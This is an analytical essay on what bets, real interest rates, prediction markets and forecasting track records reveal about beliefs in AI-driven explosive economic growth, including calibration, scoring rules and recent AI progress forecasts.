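Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. A *w* of 0.25 then describes a backer whom explosive growth would make four times as rich as they would be without it. At odds of 4:1, this person should take the bet only if they think explosive growth is more likely than not. An opponent with the same *w* could accept the bet while giving explosive growth a 40% chance, because they would pay out only if they had become richer and needed the money less. With this correction, accepting 4:1 odds is stronger evidence of the backer's confidence and weaker evidence of the opponent's doubt.

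For the August 2026 bet the correction may be small, because the bet settles as soon as output per person is 15% above its earlier peak. Someone whose income has just risen by 15% instead of the usual 2% has a *w* of about 0.89, which puts the boundary at 22%. The correction is larger if the winner keeps the money while the boom continues. It is also larger for Karnofsky, who wins if world output quadruples in twenty years. Ordinary growth of 3% a year would multiply output by 1.8 over that period, so *w* is about 0.45 and the boundary is 31%. Karnofsky also wins if output halves, in which case a dollar will be worth more to him than usual, provided that Caplan can still pay.

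A person's *w* can also be above 1 in a boom. A translator who expects AI to take her job might need money most if the economy were growing by 15%. For her the bet is insurance, and it could be worth buying even if she put the chance of explosive growth at 12%.

Bettors have tried several ways around the problem. Indexing the stakes to consumer prices preserves what they can buy but does not change *w*, which depends on how much the winner needs those purchases. Barnett and his opponents hold their stakes in shares, which might rise with the economy. If shares are worth four times as much in the explosive world as in the normal one, the difference offsets a *w* of 0.25 and the boundary returns to 20%. However, Sanders and his co-author expect AGI to lower the value of companies it can replace and raise the value of some that sell what it needs, and a fund that tracks the stock market holds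 both kinds.

Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, Moll will pay a charity if MacAskill wins. MacAskill's own wealth therefore no longer matters, and *w* depends on how much good a donation would do. A fast-growing economy might make work on AI safety more urgent, which would raise *w*. It might also create so many rich donors that another $40,000 would make little difference.

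A backer who doubts that the other side will pay should reduce *W* accordingly. With an 80% chance of being paid after a win, the boundary at 4:1 odds rises from 20% to 24%. If *w* is also 0.5, the boundary rises to 38%. Escrow would remove most of this risk, but in the August 2026 bet it would tie up $300,000 for seven years.

### A bet on the end of the world

For people who expect AI to kill everyone, *w* is zero. Their boundary is 100%, so they won't accept a bet at any odds unless the other side pays first.

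Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human values has ended the world before 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then.

Doubling money in 13 years takes a yearly return of about 5.5%. Caplan called the deal primarily a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates would stay below that level. If *p* is the probability of doomsday by 2030 and *r* is the real return on a safe investment, Caplan breaks even when (1 − *p*) × $200 = $100 × (1 + *r*)^13. The implied probability is 43% if safe investments pay 1%, and 27% if they pay 3%. He comes out ahead if the actual risk is lower than the implied probability and Yudkowsky repays him.

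The borrower's beliefs are harder to infer. Someone paying 15% on a credit card would want a loan at 5.5% even if they thought doomsday was impossible. In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

Yudkowsky replied in the same comments that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, one on a computer's match at the board game Go and one on the US presidential election, while Caplan had won every public bet he had made. Yudkowsky half-jokingly wanted Caplan to bet on human survival so that Caplan's winning streak would favor that outcome. It would therefore be wrong to quote either figure from the arithmetic, 27% or 43%, as Yudkowsky's probability of doom.

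### Interest rates as a forecast

Anyone who buys a government bond makes a deal like Caplan's, paying now to collect later if the world survives. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this in *AGI and the EMH* to infer what investors believe about AI. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect all public information.) People who expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher real interest rates to attract their money.

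The standard formula is

*r* = ρ + σ*g*

where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth rate of consumption. The term ρ (rho) measures impatience and includes the yearly risk of death, while σ (here a different quantity from the elasticity of substitution above) measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to feast and famine. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%.

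These figures assume investors are certain about growth. If they are unsure, the effect is much smaller, because a bond's repayment is worth little in a future where everyone is rich. Suppose there is a 20% chance that growth over the next ten years will be 30% a year and an 80% chance that it will be 1.8%. The average is 7.4%, which would give a real rate of 8.4% under the formula. But when each future is weighted by what a dollar is worth in it, the ten-year rate is only 4.9%, compared with 2.8% if there is no chance of explosive growth. Even if growth in the explosive case were infinite, the rate would rise only to about 5.0%.

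If investors think there is a probability *p* that money will be useless in *T* years' time, because of either extinction or limitless abundance, the yearly interest rate rises by about −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*. A 20% chance adds 2.2 percentage points to a ten-year rate but only 0.7 points to a thirty-year rate.

Chow and colleagues built a fuller model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out, and otherwise the economy grows by 30% a year. They started from a forecast by Cotra, whose estimates Davidson also used, and scaled it up and down. The original forecast corresponds to a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

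| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Without AI, the model's 30-year rate was 2.8%. Since real rates in their historical data had never gone above 5%, they concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years. They could not have inferred from interest rates whether investors expected a good or bad outcome from AI, because changing the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% moved the model's 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

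One test of the link between real interest rates and growth used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Based on that relationship, the US real rate at the end of 2022 predicted growth of 2.6% a year for the next decade. But the data go back only to 1985, the periods overlap, and none of the four countries came close to 30% growth. The researchers set out the theory more formally in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

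The evidence that extinction risk affects interest rates is indirect. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people invest less in a future they do not expect to see, but they do not show that bond traders track the risk of human extinction.

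### Do traders think about it at all?

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *AGI and the EMH* argues that traders' heads "don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all". If so, low interest rates reflect inattention and don't indicate how likely transformative AI is. GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening*, a trade-press editorial from September 2026, fits this description. It tells bond investors that humanity losing control of AI is not what they should worry about, then turns to inflation and government borrowing.

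Chow and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the market is wrong can profit from its mistake. An investor can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back more cheaply if interest rates rise. They estimate that $1 trillion is at stake in US government bonds alone, and mention that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has made such a trade. But an investor who is right about 2040 can still run out of money if rates fall before then. And if AI killed everyone before rates rose, the trade would never pay.

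Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different objection, this one to the theory: economic growth can take different forms. In Trammell's example of the string quartet, growth came from something new to buy. Suppose people expect to be able to buy a treatment in 2045 that adds twenty healthy years to their lives. They might save more to afford it, even if they also expect to be rich, and the extra saving would lower interest rates.

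Inequality could have a similar effect. If people expect AI to enrich a small elite, everyone else still has reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that the rich have more influence on asset prices, so their wish to spend early would dominate. That conclusion seems hasty, because the people who will gain most may not know it yet, while many others already fear for their jobs. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models how competition for wealth before AI arrives could also change saving and make interest rates diverge from the return on capital.

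### Real rates in 2026

Real interest rates have risen a lot since Chow and colleagues first made their argument. *US-Anleihen* (2026) reports that the 30-year real rate was 3.19% on 23 November, twice its level at the end of 2022. The ten-year real rate was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026)). When the US Treasury auctioned ten-year inflation-linked bonds on 19 November, they yielded 2.903%, the highest yield at such an auction since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026)).

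Long-term inflation-linked rates have risen by 1.6 points since the end of 2022, so an investor who bet against long inflation-linked bonds then has made money. A fund whose price falls by 20% for each point that rates rise would have lost roughly 32% of its value. The rise may have causes other than AI, so it doesn't show that markets have come to expect a singularity. If AI caused all of it, the model above would imply a 20% to 45% chance of transformative AI within about twenty years. But the current rate is only 0.4 points above the model's 2.8% for a world without AI, which would imply a chance below 10%. Choosing between these estimates would require knowing what the rate would be today if nobody expected anything from AI.

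There are many other reasons for rates to be high. *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, a Reuters report from August (Robertson, 2026), lists government deficits, expected rate increases by central banks and solid economic growth. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar firms had also issued almost $220 billion of bonds by then, twice as much as in all of 2025. That borrowing pushes rates up whether or not the data centers it pays for transform the economy.

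The bank ING has tried to separate these causes. Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge* reports ING's estimate that AI accounts for about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, and that about 70% of AI's share comes from expectations of higher productivity and growth. The ten-year real rate has risen by about one percentage point in a year, so growth expectations would account for 14% of that, or roughly 0.14 points. With σ at 1, this is compatible with investors either raising their forecast of yearly growth by 0.14 points or seeing an extra 1.4% chance that money will be useless in ten years.

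If the theory is right, interest rates rule out the market as a whole holding some views. Investors who saw a 50% chance that money would be useless in ten years would demand about 7 percentage points of extra interest, but the entire ten-year real rate is below 3%. A 5% chance would add only half a percentage point, which nobody could separate from the effects of the deficits and rate increases.

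Whether AI raises interest rates at all is less certain. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In a simple version of the standard theory, the average release either lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or lowered the yearly probability they assigned to extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 percentage points, both of which are odd responses to news of faster progress.

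Andrews and Farboodi discuss several possible explanations. Good news about AI might shift wealth toward people who own shares and leave the typical buyer of safe bonds expecting to be poorer. It might also make the government a safer borrower. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, uses official budget estimates to show how. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the US government loses $572 billion in revenue, while its mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Conversely, faster growth improves the government's finances, so lenders may accept a lower rate.

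*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, adds that people anxious about AI may save more as a precaution. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that greater uncertainty about consumption explained the declines, which counts against that part of PIMCO's case. According to their summary of a follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but this is only a guess.

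In a paper on long-run interest rates, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite the argument of Chow and colleagues and note that Federal Reserve policymakers have debated AI's effect on those rates. As long as economists disagree about whether good news on AI raises or lowers rates, a low rate is weak evidence that investors consider explosive growth unlikely.

### Prediction markets and forecasting sites

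Prediction markets let people bet directly on explosive growth. In July 2025, the play-money price on Manifold was 45% for 30% world economic growth in a single year before 2043, and 3% for such growth before 2027. In May 2025, the price for such growth before 2035 was 25%.

Metaculus forecasters state probabilities instead of buying tickets, and the site combines them. In September 2025, the combined probability from 43 forecasters was 15%, compared with Manifold's 45% for almost the same event. The Metaculus figure was also 15% in December 2024, when the middle half of forecasters ranged from 8% to 25%. All these numbers predate METR's findings and the revised forecasts of November 2026, so people answering today might give higher ones.

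In another Metaculus question, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, 166 forecasters gave a median 60% chance of at least 30% growth in one of the 15 years after human-level AI is developed. If the 43 forecasters agreed with that estimate, their 15% would imply only about a 25% chance of human-level AI arriving early enough for such growth to start by 2043. More likely, the two groups hold different views.

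Prices for distant events are poor estimates of probability even when traders are sensible. Suppose a trader believed Metaculus' 15% and wanted to correct Manifold's 45%. A bet against the event would cost 55 cents and have an 85% chance of paying a dollar in 2043. That is an expected return of about 2.5% a year, half of what a ten-year US government bond pays. So even in a market with real money, the trader would do better to buy the bond than to correct the price.

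Traders gain even less from correcting small errors. In *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000%*, Manifold traders also priced 10,000% growth before 2027 at 3%, the same as 30% growth. Growth of 10,000% would make the world economy 101 times as large within a year. Taken literally, the prices imply that if growth reached 30%, it was certain to reach 10,000%. A 3% price on such a market may therefore be indistinguishable from zero.

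With real money, the declining value of a dollar would bias the market in the other direction. A trader who thinks explosive growth is 45% likely and has a *w* of 0.25 should pay no more than 17 cents for a ticket on it. If all traders were like this, the market would show 17% even though they all believed the probability was 45%.

### Is betting a good test of belief?

Arranging a bet forces people to be precise, as the clauses about population and recessions in the August 2026 contract show. The money at stake also discourages exaggeration, since someone who calls explosive growth nearly certain should be eager to bet on it at even odds.

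Refusing a bet is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. A person who gives explosive growth a 60% chance and has a *w* of 0.25 needs odds of at least 2.7:1 to break even, so they would turn down an even bet even if they believed their own forecast.

Small bets are weak evidence of whether bettors believe what they say. A reader of Caplan's post about the doomsday bet mocked the idea of showing sincerity about "the most weighty matters of the day" with sums that are trivial next to the bettors' income. People may gladly pay $100 for publicity or a joke. Those motives are a less likely explanation for Andrew Ho's $200,000 bet against fast growth, so it is perhaps the best evidence of sincerity among these bets.

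A long winning streak does not show that someone's probabilities are good, either. Another reader observed that he could bet ten Austrian-school economists, some of whom fear runaway inflation, that the dollar would survive until 2030. He would probably win all ten bets without showing any skill. Sanders suggested in the same discussion that Caplan's talent was finding people willing to make bad bets.

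A bet would be more informative if both sides published their probabilities alongside the odds. In their terms on Bet On It, Barnett and Sanders gave theirs only in words. Barnett sees a "decent chance" that AGI will supercharge growth by 2043, and Sanders sees "very little chance". The 4:1 odds imply only that Barnett's probability is probably above 20% and Sanders's is probably below it.

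## Checking calibration before the event can happen

Researchers can score a probability forecast once the event happens or its deadline passes. For a growth singularity, that could take decades, and a single outcome would be little evidence of whose probability was better. Researchers can check forecasters sooner by looking at questions that resolve earlier and at how forecasts change over time.

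### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
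|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | −3.91 | −0.02 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Under both rules, forecasters can expect their best score if they state what they believe. Suppose someone believes the probability is *q* but states *p*. Their expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on *p*, and the squared term is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The expected log score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). It peaks where its derivative, *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is zero, again when *p* equals *q*.

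Some sensible-looking scoring rules reward people for misreporting their beliefs. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome instead of its square, someone who believed 20% would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 20% but only 0.20 for saying 0%.

A forecaster who believes 1% and rounds it to 0% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0001, but risks an infinite penalty under the log score if the event happens. The log score therefore discourages people more strongly from dismissing explosive growth entirely, though a single careless 0% forecast can outweigh an otherwise good record.

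### What one outcome can teach

Suppose one forecaster gives a 2% chance to 15% growth by the end of 2033 and another gives it 20%. If no explosion comes, the first forecaster gave that outcome 98% and the second gave it 80%, so the evidence favors the first by a factor of 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. If the explosion does come, the evidence favors the second by 0.20/0.02, a factor of 10. (The logarithms of these ratios are the differences between the log scores in the table.)

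An observer who starts out equally confident in the two forecasters should be only 55% confident in the 2% forecaster if 2033 passes without explosive growth, but 91% confident in the 20% forecaster if explosive growth occurs. If Moll wins his bet against MacAskill, that will therefore be only weak evidence that 20% was too high.

About twelve independent non-events of this kind would favor the 2% forecaster by a factor of 10. Successive years in the same economy are not independent, because the same unknown facts about AI affect all of them. Even a hundred independent events are a modest sample. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each a 20% chance should not be surprised if anywhere from 12 to 28 happen.

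### Evidence that arrives sooner

Some forecasts of very fast growth can be checked soon. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's forecast that double-digit growth would arrive within 12 to 18 months, by about the middle of 2027, and that triple-digit growth was possible within about five years. An OpenAI employee known as Roon guessed that US growth would exceed 5% in 2027. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* fits a standard textbook model to quarterly growth since late 2020 and calculates a range that should contain 99% of quarters if nothing fundamental changes. A quarter with growth at a 10% annual rate would fall well outside that range, but one at 5% would not, so Roon could be right even if nothing fundamental had changed.

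Leading indicators are events that should be more likely if explosive growth is coming. Suppose a forecaster gives explosive growth a 20% chance. The forecaster also gives some robotics milestone a 90% chance of being reached by 2029 if explosive growth is coming, and a 30% chance if it is not. The milestone then has a 42% chance overall. Reaching it should raise the forecast for explosive growth to 0.18/0.42, or 43%, and missing it should lower that forecast to 0.02/0.58, or 3.4%.

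Agreeing on these numbers before the milestone is the hard part. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters stated what several hypothetical AI evaluation results would imply. For example, they estimated the probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Such answers make a result harder to explain away afterwards, but the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk suggests that people may still not change their minds much.

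Organizers can also score people within weeks by having them predict a skilled panel's answers. One group of superforecasters might estimate the chance of 15% growth by 2050 while a second group, which cannot see the estimates, predicts their median and is scored on its squared error. If both groups have the same evidence and reason carefully, the easiest way to predict the panel is to work out the right answer. Two groups can also predict each other, which gives everyone a reason to think hard about the question.

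However, someone who believes the chance is 30% but expects the panel to say 3% will score best by saying 3%. Someone who notices an important argument that the panel has overlooked gains nothing by using it. The method therefore checks long-range accuracy only if the panel is accurate. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute uses a slower version, in which the panel's votes at the end of 2030 will decide which scenario came closest. Those voters will have five more years of evidence than the forecasters had, so predicting their votes is a better test than predicting a panel today.

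### Forecasts that drift

Forecasts can also look suspicious before any outcome is known, if they drift predictably in one direction. In the robotics example, the forecaster has a 42% chance of moving up to 43% and a 58% chance of moving down to 3.4%. The weighted average is 20%, the forecaster's starting estimate. Whatever evidence a rational forecaster expects to see, the average of their possible later estimates should equal their current one, so someone who expects their probability to be higher next year, on average, should raise it now.

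Estimates can still fall more often than they rise. Suppose someone gives explosive growth by 2033 a 20% chance, spread equally over the two halves of the period. There is a 90% chance that the first half will pass without explosive growth, in which case the estimate should fall to 11%, and a 10% chance that explosive growth will occur and the estimate will jump to 100%. The average, weighted by those chances, is still 20%, so a slow decline during uneventful years is not a sign of bad reasoning.

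The rule also applies only to the probability of a fixed event, not to its expected date. A forecaster who always gives the event a 3.4% chance of happening in the coming year will have a median date 20 years away, and it will stay 20 years away for as long as the event doesn't happen. Such forecasts can be consistent, though people often mock them.

The size of the changes matters too. On average, the squared changes in a rational forecast add up to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the question resolves, where *p* is the starting probability. For a forecast that starts at 20%, the total is 0.16. Someone whose estimate moves up or down by 20 percentage points every month reaches that total in four months, and is probably overreacting to news.

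Forecasts of AI progress have mostly moved toward earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues find this shift for AGI in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. One exception was Kokotajlo, who in 2025 moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030, though he moved it earlier again this year.

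When thousands of people shift their forecasts together, this is weaker evidence of poor calibration than their number suggests, because they may all have reacted to the same surprise. Repeated shifts in one direction are stronger evidence. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes how a METR employee made forecasts for the whole of 2026 on 14 January and a month later found the ones about software engineering much too conservative.

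### The record on AI progress

Several questions about AI in the 2022 tournament have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants gave to the actual outcomes. Three of the questions were about scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

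| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favor the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four probably happened because language models improved faster than expected, so the true factor may not be much higher than the 3.7 from the Olympiad alone.

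More recent forecasts have often been too low as well. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that an AI model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. It stood at 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened LEAP's spring survey on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

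Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by 31 December would have meant doubling about every seven months, the average pace since 2019. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, had forecast 6 hours, which requires doubling about every four months. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he considered that forecast on track in late October. He attributes many of his other misses to assuming that progress would fall partway back to its slower pace before 2024.

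Experts were even more cautious about the next few years. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, although doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours would reach it by September 2027. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

These comparisons are imprecise because long tasks are hard to measure. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper confidence limit for one model was 2.3 times the central estimate, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. A forecast that differs from the measured value by less than a factor of two may therefore still be correct.

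Todd's other comparisons mostly show the same bias. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems with known answers, he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts. AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, by a small margin.

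### A Millennium Prize Problem by 2040

The largest surprise came in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and people had solved only one by the summer of 2026. In August and September 2025, LEAP surveyed 277 experts and 58 superforecasters on the chance that AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help to solve it (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert put it at 60% by 2040 (Murphy et al.). The top quarter of experts gave 81% or more and the bottom quarter 30% or less (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). For 2030, the medians for experts and superforecasters were both about 20%.

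On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The solution shows how these equations can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The work took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to Metz in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Two independent groups confirmed it by computer the next day (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, 2026).

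The event's early arrival doesn't show that a forecast of 60% by 2040 was wrong, since events with a 60% chance usually happen. The forecasts of the date were further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054. The median of 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though that question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of a solution that year at 5% (Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

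Some of the forecasters who were most wrong about the mathematics may receive excellent scores, because official recognition comes years after a solution is published. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does. The institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland therefore gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

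Even if the Navier–Stokes solution counted as published on the day OpenAI announced it, the institute could not accept it before September 2028, so LEAP's question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no". Todd calls his estimate of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off", but as an answer to LEAP's question it would then earn a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.005. Someone who foresaw the breakthrough and answered 90% without reading the rules would score 0.81.

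The question for 2030 could still resolve yes or no. The institute took seven years to recognize the one earlier solution, and a similar delay would push recognition of the Riemann proof to 2033. It has not decided whether to award the prize for that proof, and its president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). A growth forecast could likewise be scored incorrectly if an economic transformation does not show up in the official statistics.

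Forecasters disagree about what to learn from these misses. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts see a single large error, an underestimate of AI from 2022 to 2026 that affected many questions at once, and expect forecasts to return to their normal accuracy later. Others suspect that the usual method is at fault. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust slightly. This works well for elections, but for AI it may do worse than taking one big idea seriously, such as the steady gains from adding computing power. The second explanation seems stronger, because forecasters could have corrected a single underestimate of the long-run trend within a year, but they kept making the same error after they had seen it.

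### Forecasts that promised too much growth

Predictions of economic growth have erred in the other direction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted a singularity in the 2040s, wrote in a 2001 essay that accelerating technology would enable the US economy to grow by more than 3.5% a year without inflation. The Foundation for American Innovation treats this as a forecast for 2002 onward. Growth exceeded 3.5% in only two of the next 23 years, in 2004 during the housing boom and in 2021 during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but the deepest one since the Great Depression came several years later. His wording was loose enough that he could deny having made a firm forecast, and he left the key paragraph out of later versions of the essay.

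In 2024 Kurzweil argued that official statistics miss most of the value of digital products. MIT bought the computer he used as a student for about $3.1 million in 1963, but a far more powerful smartphone adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. He also estimated from the time American users spent on social media that it was worth more than $1 trillion a year to them.

The argument has some merit, but the effect is too small. Growth averaged a little over 2% in this period, so he needs to explain a gap of more than one percentage point a year. A trillion dollars was about 5% of US output in 2020, which would add 0.3 points a year if spread over the 16 years after Facebook's founding in 2004. The explanation also makes the original forecast much harder to test, because low GDP growth would no longer count against it.

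William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear before growth accelerated. In his 2015 model, a singularity depends on how easily information, such as computing and software, can replace ordinary inputs. If replacement is easy, cheaper computing leads people to buy so much more of it that its share of the economy rises, until the fastest-improving part of the economy determines overall growth. If replacement is hard, computing's share falls, as in the weak-link examples above.

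Nordhaus checked US data for several such signs, including faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to owners of capital, and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock. Most of his tests were negative. The two shares were rising, but too slowly to suggest that a singularity was near.

Some of these signs have since become stronger. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI spending rose from the equivalent of about 0.15% of US GDP in 2023 to 0.8% in 2025, even as the price of AI output collapsed. Purchases must therefore have grown faster than prices fell, as Nordhaus's model predicts if replacement is easy. But the same thing happens when people first discover a useful product, and part of the AI spending is investment in models that may never pay off.

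Faster economy-wide growth would be better evidence. By January 2026, US growth had exceeded an annual rate of 3.5% in most quarters of Donald Trump's second term, but a few quarters at that rate are within the normal range. In October, Todd saw no large effect of AI on GDP or employment.

### From AI to growth, and from years to decades

The people who were right about AI have not yet had a chance to show that they are right about growth. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP by now, but optimists and skeptics agreed on this, so the result does not favor either side.

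Forecasting growth may also take different skills from forecasting AI capabilities. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo described the years up to 2026. His technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write out their reasoning and then act as agents. His political and cultural predictions, such as the internet splitting along ideological lines, did much worse. Extending a steady trend works well for predicting what AI models will be able to do, but growth also depends on whether voters turn against data centers and whether governments let machines run factories, which can't be predicted that way.

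Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in language models but overestimated progress in physical technologies, and explosive growth would probably require both. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air, the medians were 0.32 and 0.60 million tons a year, respectively, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both kinds of technology, which made them more accurate about language models and less accurate about physical technologies.

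Yudkowsky described the Riemann hypothesis as the mathematical result that people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says he may be right, but that the ability to prove the hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. If it doesn't, the proof would be a poor leading indicator of growth.

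Good short-range forecasters have not shown that they can forecast decades ahead. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than individuals, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

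That result limits what a good forecasting record can show about a growth singularity. Someone who predicted 2% growth in US output per person every year would have had a respectable record for 150 years, and would keep it until growth exploded. People who expect things to continue as they are do well on short-range questions, so their scores can't show who would recognize a break in the pattern.

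A good record of predicting AI progress doesn't show that someone's long-range growth forecasts are well calibrated either. Ajeya Cotra came third among 421 people in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025 (Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*). She had also put the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at 80%, which was effectively a forecast of 20–30% world growth. Her contest result is a good reason to take her forecasts of AI for next year seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about the world economy in 2080.

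Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about the arrival of advanced AI, which found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, objects that probabilities of human extinction from AI do not come from any validated method. The same objection partly applies to probabilities of explosive growth, because economists can test their growth models against history but not against an economy in which machines do most of the work.

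One possible remedy is to test AI forecasters on past events. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then asking it to forecast them. Researchers could in principle check many long-range forecasts this way without waiting. But the results would apply to the AI's judgment, not human experts', and history contains few breaks in the growth trend to test it on.

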